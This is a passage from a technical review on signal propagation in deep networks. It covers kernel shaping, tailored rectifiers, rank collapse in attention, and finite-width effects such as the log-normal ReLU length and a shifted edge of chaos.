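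Martens and colleagues impose the conditions on every part of the network that has a single input and output. Otherwise, one skip connection from the first layer to the last would make the overall kernel appear well-behaved even though the long chain of layers beside it remained untrainable. In a plain chain, the slope condition becomes μ = ζ^{1/L} for each layer.

To meet the conditions, they replace the activation φ(x) with

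γ(φ(αx + β) + δ).

The constants stay fixed during training, and the adjacent weights and biases could absorb them, so the network can still represent the same functions. Centring determines δ = −E[φ(αZ + β)], and unit variance then determines γ. A numerical solver finds α and β from the two slope conditions.

For deep networks one can nearly solve the equations by hand. The constant α is small, so only the behaviour of φ near β matters. Let R_2 = φ″(β)/φ′(β) and R_3 = φ‴(β)/φ′(β). To leading order, the condition on the variance map is

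½R_2² + R_3 = 0,

which determines β. The weight on degree 2 is about α²R_2²/2, and setting it equal to ζ^{1/L} − 1 determines α. Finally γ ≈ 1/(αφ′(β)). For tanh, the first equation gives tanh β = ±1/2. For softplus, it gives β = ln(3/2). The table compares these approximations with the published constants for 100 layers and ζ = 1.5, taking the negative solution for tanh.

| Constant | tanh, by hand | tanh, published | Softplus, by hand | Softplus, published |
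|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | −0.549 | −0.560 | 0.405 | 0.408 |
| α | 0.0901 | 0.0904 | 0.225 | 0.228 |
| γ | 14.8 | 14.9 | 7.40 | 7.30 |

Li and colleagues compare the published softplus shift with their stability condition, ¾φ″(0)² + φ‴(0) ≤ 0. They give the threshold as ln(5/4) and conclude that the shift is safe, but their derivative formulas lead to ln(7/4) ≈ 0.56, which would put the shift on the unstable side. However, their networks do not subtract the activation's mean. Subtracting it changes ¾ to ½ in the condition and the threshold to ln(3/2), so Deep Kernel Shaping places softplus almost exactly at the boundary, as its second condition requires.

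The approximation also gives the final kernel. With almost all the nonlinear weight on degree 2, the equation is dρ/dt = −(ln ζ) ρ(1 − ρ). It divides ρ/(1 − ρ) by ζ over the whole network:

K(ρ) = ρ/(ζ − (ζ − 1)ρ).

In the branching process, each individual splits in two at rate ln ζ. Softplus, tanh and Swish all end up with this kernel, although their original kernels behave very differently. At ζ = 1.5, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

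Martens and colleagues found that training speed was not very sensitive to ζ. At 100 layers, networks with ζ = 1.01 or ζ = 100 trained only somewhat more slowly than those with ζ = 1.5, while networks with ζ = 1.001 or ζ = 10,000 trained much more slowly. By the formula, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.083 at ζ = 100 and 0.0009 at ζ = 10,000. The result at ζ = 100 shows that a network can lose much of its input geometry and still train well.

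The ReLU does not fit the method because rescaling its input is equivalent to rescaling its output, which makes one of the four constants redundant. Martens and colleagues therefore dropped the condition on the slope of the variance map for the ReLU, and these networks trained more slowly than those with other activations.

### Tailored rectifiers

Zhang and colleagues solve this problem with the leaky ReLU, which preserves every variance and has slope 1 at correlation one. They use its negative slope s to set the composed kernel at zero,

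K_L(0) = η,

with η equal to 0.9 or 0.95. K_L(0) falls steadily as s rises from 0 to 1, so a binary search finds s. For η = 0.9, the slope is about 0.43 at 50 layers, 0.57 at 100 and 0.84 at 1,000. They call the result a tailored rectifier and prove that its composed kernel converges to a solution of the leaky-ReLU equation.

These values of η are surprisingly high. At η = 0.9, the output correlation tends to 0.88 for opposite inputs and to 0.92 for inputs with correlation 0.5 as depth grows. A plain 12-layer ReLU network has K_12(0) = 0.897 and nearly the same kernel. The method therefore gives a network of any depth roughly the kernel of a 12-layer ReLU network at η = 0.9, or of a 20-layer one at η = 0.95.

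For smooth activations, the requirements are μ = 1 and K_L″(1) = τ, with τ between 0.2 and 0.5. The same quadratic approximation gives dρ/dt = (τ/2)(1 − ρ)², so orthogonal inputs end at correlation τ/(2 + τ), which is between 0.09 and 0.2.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their reference was the ResNet, the standard image classifier, which has skip connections and batch normalisation. They removed both to obtain plain networks. The convolution filters in these networks start with non-zero weights only at the centre, so at initialisation the network acts on each image position like a fully connected network. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent after 90 passes through the data. K-FAC is an optimiser that rescales the gradient using an estimate of the loss's curvature.

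| Layers, optimiser | ResNet | Plain ReLU, edge of chaos | Plain softplus, Deep Kernel Shaping | Plain tailored rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, K-FAC | 76.4 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| 50, SGD | 76.3 | 63.7 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| 101, K-FAC | 77.8 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| 101, SGD | 77.9 | 41.6 | 68.3 | 70.0 |

Shaping helped most with SGD at 101 layers, where the ordinary ReLU network did 22 points worse than at 50 layers and the tailored rectifier did one point worse. With K-FAC and twice as many passes, the tailored rectifier came within 0.6 points of the ResNet at 50 layers and 1.7 at 101. When skip connections were restored with weight 0.8 on the skip path, but batch normalisation was not, tailored rectifiers with K-FAC matched the ResNets after 90 passes and beat them by 0.4 and 0.8 points after 180.

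With K-FAC, the ReLU networks at the edge of chaos reached training accuracies as high as those of the networks with tailored rectifiers. In that comparison, shaping therefore improved generalisation but not the fit to the training data. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that a network can fit its training set even when its kernel has lost the information needed for new inputs.

The exact shape of the kernel seems to matter much less than avoiding collapse. In 50-layer networks trained with K-FAC, softplus scored 74.3 under Deep Kernel Shaping, which sets K_L(0) = 0, and 74.4 under the tailored method for smooth activations, where K_L(0) is at most about 0.2. The tailored rectifier scored 74.6 with K_L(0) of at least 0.9. The choice of optimiser affected the score more than the large differences between these kernels did.

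### Normalisation without skip connections

Normalisation layers alone do not replace shaping. In the same experiments, with 101-layer ReLU networks trained by SGD, batch normalisation raised accuracy from 41.6 to 43.4 per cent, and layer normalisation lowered it to 28.6 per cent. Batch normalisation helped more at 50 layers, raising accuracy from 63.7 to 72.6 per cent, but layer normalisation again lowered it, to 58.1 per cent.

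Joudaki and Hofmann showed that a network with layer normalisation still has a one-variable correlation map, which depends on whether the normalisation comes before or after the activation. Martens and colleagues note that layer normalisation leaves correlations unchanged when it follows an activation that Deep Kernel Shaping has already centred.

Batch normalisation makes each representation depend on the other inputs in the batch, so in general the correlation between two inputs after a layer is not a function of ρ alone. The calculation is still simple when all n inputs in the batch have the same pairwise correlation ρ. Subtracting each neuron's batch mean removes their common component and changes every pairwise correlation to −1/(n − 1), whatever ρ was. A ReLU then raises it to about 1/π for large n, and the next normalisation resets it to −1/(n − 1), so the typical correlation never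 approaches 1.

Small differences within the batch grow instead, because the normalisation divides by a variance of about 1 − 1/π. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by 1/(1 − 1/π) ≈ 1.47, the slope of the centred ReLU. Gradients grow at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradients explode in deep batch-normalised networks without skip connections, and suggest that this explains their results.

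### Attention and rank collapse

In a Transformer, the kernel also has to describe the similarity between the tokens of one input. An attention layer replaces each token's representation with a weighted average of all the tokens' representations, multiplied by a weight matrix. If Σ is the matrix of inner products between n tokens and P is the matrix of averaging weights, a wide random layer changes Σ to PΣPᵀ. The weights in P come from a softmax of learned scores. If all scores are zero, every entry of P is 1/n and all tokens become identical after one layer. The matrix of token representations then has rank one, so this failure is called rank collapse.

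A skip connection delays the collapse, and for equal scores the effect has a simple formula. Suppose all pairs of tokens have correlation ρ, and the skip connection carries a share r of the variance. Let ρ̄ = (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n be the average correlation over all pairs, including each token with itself. Attention preserves the average entry of Σ but lowers the diagonal to r + (1 − r)ρ̄. After each token is rescaled to unit length, the new average satisfies

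ρ̄′/(1 − ρ̄′) = (1/r) · ρ̄/(1 − ρ̄).

With fixed r, the tokens therefore collapse exponentially fast. For r = 1/2, ten layers raise an average correlation of 0.5 to 0.999. In a ReLU network with a fixed skip connection, the collapse is slower, at rate 1/L², so the problem is more urgent in attention. Setting the branch share to 1 − r = v/L again prevents the collapse, because r^{−L} tends to e^v. With v = 1, an average correlation of 0.5 rises only to 0.731 at any large depth.

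Shaped attention changes the averaging matrix instead. It replaces P with

I + P − U,

where U has every entry equal to 1/n, and divides the scores by a constant that grows with the size of the network. When the scores are zero, this matrix is the identity and the tokens keep their geometry. Small random scores add a small random matrix at each layer. These additions have mean zero to first order, so over L layers they accumulate like √L times their size, and scores of order 1/√L give a non-trivial limit. This is the same scaling as for the leaky ReLU's slope. Hayou recounts that Noci and colleagues extended the theory of shaped networks to Transformers in 2023, with a limiting covariance that stays random when width and depth grow together.

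## What finite width changes

All the limits so far let the width go to infinity at a fixed depth, and only then let the depth grow. A real network has finite width n and depth L, so its averages over a layer's neurons differ from their expectations by a relative amount of order 1/√n, and these errors carry over to the next layer. How well the composed kernel K_L describes the network depends on whether later layers shrink, add up or amplify the errors.

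### How wide the proofs require a network to be

Daniely and colleagues bound the width at which a random network's kernel is within ε of its limit for a given pair of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the normalised activation and its first two derivatives never exceed C in size. In a plain chain of L layers, it is then enough that

n ≥ (4C⁴)^{L+1} ln(8L/δ)/ε².

For the ReLU, a width of order L² ln(L/δ)/ε² is enough, provided ε is at most of order 1/L.

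For tanh, C is about 1.59, so each extra layer multiplies the required width by about 26. A ten-layer network at ε = 0.1 would need more than 10¹⁷ neurons per layer. The ReLU bound requires far less width, but its condition on ε means that the smallest width it covers still grows like L⁴.

Both bounds come from the same argument. Each layer adds a new sampling error and multiplies the error from earlier layers by at most β, so L layers produce at most 1 + β + … + β^{L−1} times the error of a single layer. The required width grows with the square of this sum. For the ReLU near unit variance, β is almost exactly 1, so the sum is about L. For bounded activations, Daniely and colleagues use a worst case over all variances and correlations, β = 2C², which is about 5 for tanh.

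A tanh layer is much less sensitive than that in practice. At unit variance, it multiplies a small error in the variance by 0.46. Near correlation 0, where distinct inputs end up, it multiplies a small error in the correlation by a_1² = 0.93. Old errors therefore fade. Each layer adds a new error of variance 1/n to the correlation, and the total variance settles at

1/(n(1 − a_1⁴)) ≈ 7.5/n,

however deep the network is. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the standard deviation is about 0.09.

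This estimate suggests that the exponential in the bound comes from the proof technique, at least for inputs that start a fixed distance apart. Daniely and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial bound holds, and conjecture that many activations behave as well as the ReLU. But the noise hides small kernel values. For two inputs that start at correlation 0.5, K_L falls below 0.09 after about 26 layers, and from then on the network's actual correlation is mostly noise. The classifiers built on exponentially small kernel values would therefore need enormous widths.

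### The length of a ReLU representation becomes random

In a critical network the errors do not fade. The ReLU allows an exact calculation. Let r_L be the squared length of a representation after L layers, divided by its expected value. Each layer multiplies it by

(1/n) Σ_i 2 max(0, g_i)²,

where the g_i are independent standard Gaussians. A single term has mean 1 and second moment 4 × 3/2 = 6, so its variance is 5. The average over n neurons then has mean 1 and second moment 1 + 5/n. The factors at different layers are independent, which gives

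E[r_L] = 1 and E[r_L²] = (1 + 5/n)^L ≈ e^{5L/n}.

The variance of r_L is therefore small only if L is much smaller than n/5. The logarithm ln r_L is a sum of L independent terms, each with mean about −5/(2n) and variance about 5/n, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian with mean −5L/(2n) and variance 5L/n.

| L/n | Standard deviation of r_L | Median of r_L | Networks with r_L above its mean |
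|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.29 | 21% |
| 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 13% |

When depth equals width, most networks shrink their inputs severely, and a few with very long representations keep the mean at 1.

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved this log-normal limit with explicit error bounds. For layers of different widths, the variance of ln r_L is 5 Σ 1/n_l, so one layer of 10 neurons adds as much variance as 100 layers of 1,000. The weights need not be Gaussian. Beyond their variance, only their fourth moment matters, and only in the first layer.

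Their proof also explains the 5 in another way, by expanding E[r_L²] as a sum over pairs of paths through the network. Two paths meet at the same neuron in a given layer with probability 1/n, and a meeting multiplies their contribution by 6, so each layer contributes a factor of 1 + (6 − 1)/n. In a linear network, a meeting multiplies their contribution by only 3, and the variance is 2L/n.

The theorem also covers gradients. With symmetric weights, the pattern of active and inactive ReLU neurons behaves like independent coin flips, and the derivative of the output with respect to the input follows the same log-normal law. Setting σ_w² = 2 therefore keeps the mean squared gradient constant, but at L = n a typical network's gradient still vanishes.

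Hanin and Nica use the linear case to show that the order of the limits matters. If n goes to infinity at fixed L, ln r_L tends to 0. If L goes to infinity at fixed n, it tends to −∞, because each factor has mean 1 and so its logarithm has a negative mean. (They print +∞.)

### The correlation follows a stochastic differential equation

Two inputs to an ordinary ReLU network also have a random correlation. Li and colleagues approximate it by

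ρ_{l+1} ≈ G(ρ_l) + m(ρ_l)/n + s(ρ_l) ξ_l/√n,

where m and s are fixed functions and the ξ_l are independent standard Gaussians. Infinite-width theory keeps only G. In their simulations of 150 layers with 150 neurons each, correlations approached 1 faster than that theory predicts. Li and colleagues explain that s vanishes at ρ = 1, so a correlation that chance has pushed close to 1 tends to get stuck there.

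The size of this effect can be calculated for two nearly identical inputs. About n/2 neurons are active, the same ones for both inputs. At each layer, the random weights into these neurons multiply the squared sine of the angle between the inputs by a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, with n/2 − 1 and n/2 degrees of freedom. The logarithm of this ratio averages about −2/n. Finite width therefore multiplies the typical value of 1 − ρ by about e^{−2L/n}, and once L is well above n, 1 − ρ decays exponentially instead of following the 1/L² law.

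One ReLU layer changes the correlation by an amount that does not shrink as the width n grows, so the chain has no continuous limit. Li and colleagues obtain one by shaping the activation. They give the leaky ReLU a slope of 1 − c/√n for negative inputs and increase depth in proportion to width. Each layer then makes a deterministic change of order 1/n and a random change of order 1/√n. Over a number of layers proportional to n, both accumulate to order 1, and the matrix of inner products converges to the solution of a stochastic differential equation.

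For two inputs one can derive the equation for ρ from a classical result. A shaped layer is almost linear, so the new correlation is close to the sample correlation of n Gaussian pairs. This has mean ρ − ρ(1 − ρ²)/(2n) and variance (1 − ρ²)²/n, to leading order. With t = l/n as time and B as Brownian motion,

dρ = [(c²/2π)(√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ) − ½ρ(1 − ρ²)] dt + (1 − ρ²) dB.

The term with c² is the infinite-width equation for shaped networks. The other two come from finite width and remain even if c = 0, when the network is linear. In that case z = artanh ρ satisfies

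dz = ½ tanh(z) dt + dB,

which carries z towards +∞ or −∞. A linear network preserves all correlations at infinite width, but at finite width it eventually makes any two inputs parallel or opposite.

The noise can easily change the correlation more than the shaping does. For c = 1, L = n and inputs with correlation 0.3, the infinite-width equation gives a final correlation of 0.38. One standard deviation of the noise in z, acting alone, would move the correlation to −0.60 or 0.86. At L/n = 0.05, the noise would still move it to 0.09 or 0.49. Li and colleagues found that their equation matched the whole distribution of correlations in finite networks, which was broad and skewed. They criticise earlier shaping methods for choosing the activation from a deterministic estimate of the correlation. This criticism applies most strongly to networks whose depth is comparable to their width.

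### Residual networks in which the two limits commute

Shaping makes the activation nearly linear, but a fresh random matrix still multiplies the whole representation at every layer. A residual network with small branches avoids this, because the skip connection copies the representation unchanged. Let

Y_l = Y_{l−1} + A_l φ(Y_{l−1})/√L,

where φ is the ReLU and the entries of A_l have variance 1/n. The inner product of the random branch with Y_{l−1} changes the squared length by a relative amount of variance 2/(nL). All L layers together contribute 2/n, compared with 5L/n in the plain ReLU network. Other sources of noise, such as the changing share of positive coordinates, are also of order 1/n in total.

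Hayou and Yang (2023) proved in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* that the covariance of such a network tends to the same deterministic limit however n and L go to infinity, including when they grow in proportion. This justifies taking the width to infinity first, even for a network about as deep as it is wide. Their bound on the root-mean-square error is of order 1/√n + 1/√L. Hayou improved it to 1/√n + 1/L and extended the result to unequal branch scales.

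The two proofs take the limits in opposite orders. Hayou and Yang fix the width and let the depth go to infinity first. The small random branches then add up to a diffusion in n dimensions,

dY = (|φ(Y)|/√n) dB,

with B an n-dimensional Brownian motion. For a single neuron with a positive starting value, this is geometric Brownian motion, and a neuron that starts negative never moves. For large n the noise in the kernel averages out, leaving the deterministic equation. Hayou removes the noise first by taking the width to infinity, so only the error of Euler's method remains. This is why the improved bound has 1/L instead of 1/√L.

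In Hayou's simulations at width 256, the error in the covariance was 0.013 with 2 layers and 0.018 with 256 layers. When width and depth grew together to 4,000, the covariance approached its limit. But it stayed random in shaped fully connected networks and in shaped residual networks whose skip connection has a fixed weight below 1. In those residual networks, a layer's direct contribution to the output decays exponentially with the number of layers above it, much as in a network without skip connections.

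These theorems describe the kernel at initialisation. In *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, Zhang and Hayou (2026) extend them to any fixed number of gradient steps, but only for linear networks. If training clips large gradients, the output converges in mean square as width and depth grow in any order. Without clipping this fails, and they obtain only convergence in probability, which allows rare networks to behave very differently. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the preprint of Hayou's article, argues that the order of the limits could matter even for large language models, most of which are much wider than they are deep, because the errors from finite width and finite depth shrink at different rates and a small change in one dimension could therefore have an effect.

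### The edge of chaos moves

Finite width also changes which weight variance is critical. In *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, published in November 2026, Arn Caesar follows D, the squared distance between the representations of two nearby inputs. Each layer multiplies D by

(σ_w²/n) Σ_i φ′(z_i)² η_i²,

where z_i is the input to neuron i and η_i is the difference between its inputs in the two cases, scaled to unit variance. At infinite width this factor is the slope χ. At finite width it fluctuates, and because the logarithm is concave, these fluctuations lower the expected change in ln D per layer. So ln D performs a random walk with drift

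ln χ − A/n.

The main part of A is ½(3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1). This equals 1 for a linear network and 5/2 for the ReLU, and both values match the drift of ln r_L. For tanh, A also includes smaller contributions, which arise from random changes in the variance q and as the difference between the inputs partly aligns with the signal.

The typical distance stays constant when ln χ = A/n. This requires χ > 1, so the weights must be larger than at infinite width. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, A is 1.68 and the critical σ_w² increases by about 7.9/n, from 1.761 at infinite width to 1.884 at n = 64.

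The shift is larger without biases. The infinite-width edge is at σ_w² = 1, but a tanh network of width 64 is critical at σ_w² = 1.31. At that point q* is 0.17 and χ is about 1.0195, so n ln χ ≈ 1.24, which equals A. Near σ_w² = 1, ln χ grows only with the square of σ_w² − 1, so σ_w² must exceed 1 by an amount of order 1/√n to offset a drift of order 1/n. At width 256 the critical value is still 1.13. These values use only the first correction in 1/n; including all orders numerically changes 1.31 to 1.30.

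#### Typical networks and averages over networks

Earlier studies disagreed about whether the edge moves. Calculations of averages over many networks found no shift at order 1/n, while simulations of single networks put the transition at larger weights. Caesar attributes the disagreement to the difference between the mean and the median, which also separates the average r_L from its typical value. On the infinite-width edge, a tanh network of width 64 with σ_b² = 0.05 typically shrinks D by a factor of 14 over 100 layers, but rare networks make the mean of D grow. The critical point for the mean therefore lies at slightly smaller weights than the infinite-width edge. The critical point for the median is more useful to someone training one network, because that network will usually be a typical one.

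The same walk describes gradients. The derivative matrix of a stack of layers has the same singular values as its transpose, so multiplying a random vector by either matrix changes its length by a factor with the same distribution. For a gradient that starts in a random direction at the output, this is exact at every width and does not require the usual assumption that the backward pass has independent weights. In a tanh network of width 64 with σ_b² = 0.05, the squared gradient 96 layers back from the output is typically 8 per cent of its starting size on the infinite-width edge and 83 per cent on the corrected one. The same drift would reduce it to about a quarter over 240 layers of 300 neurons, the size Schoenholz and colleagues used. This supports their view that finite width caused the deviations they saw near the edge.

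#### Tests of the shift

Given the previous layer, the neurons of a layer receive independent Gaussian pairs, so Caesar could simulate two inputs exactly by drawing these pairs, without any weight matrices. At widths of 64 and 256, the measured drift on the infinite-width edge was within 2 per cent of the formula. With biases, the formula for the shift was accurate at widths of 256 and above, but 13 per cent too small at width 64. It fails for very narrow networks with small q*, where the variance takes too many layers to settle.

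A second test used random orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths exactly and so remove much of the noise. The infinite-width edge is the same, but the theory predicts that A falls from 1.68 to 0.51. The measured shift was about a quarter of that with Gaussian weights, somewhat less than predicted. Caesar could not explain the discrepancy of 13 to 18 per cent.

Pairs of inputs to the same network share its weights, so their distances are not independent. In 1,000 networks with 200 layers of 64 neurons, 93 per cent of nearby pairs moved closer together. Differences between networks accounted for 40 per cent of the variance of ln D, and differences between pairs in the same network accounted for the other 60 per cent.

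For the training test, Caesar trained tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two epochs, with 100 random starts per setting. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent. In the last two rows, the method also sets q* to suit the depth and scales the first layer so that the signal starts near q*.

| Initialisation | Gaussian, 32 layers | Gaussian, 96 layers | Orthogonal, 32 layers | Orthogonal, 96 layers |
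|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_w² = 1, no biases | 94.4 | 71.3 | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| Infinite-width edge | 95.1 | 89.3 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| Finite-width edge | 95.2 | 90.3 | 95.8 | 95.5 |

The correction for finite width made no clear difference to accuracy. With Gaussian weights and 96 layers, the gain over the infinite-width edge was 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.2. At 32 layers, the corrected networks reached 85 per cent training accuracy after 159 steps instead of 164. Most of the improvement over σ_w² = 1 came from the choice of q* and the scaling of the first layer. Orthogonal weights helped much more than moving the edge did, which suggests that the random fluctuations themselves harm a deep, narrow network more than a slightly misplaced critical point does.

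The best training evidence for the shift comes from a search over weight variances on Fashion-MNIST. The variances that worked best for the standard initialisation lay on either side of 1.31, not around the infinite-width value of 1. However, the correction does not help when a network is much deeper than it is wide. With 96 layers of 32 neurons, MNIST accuracy was 66 per cent on the corrected edge and 68 per cent on the infinite-width edge.
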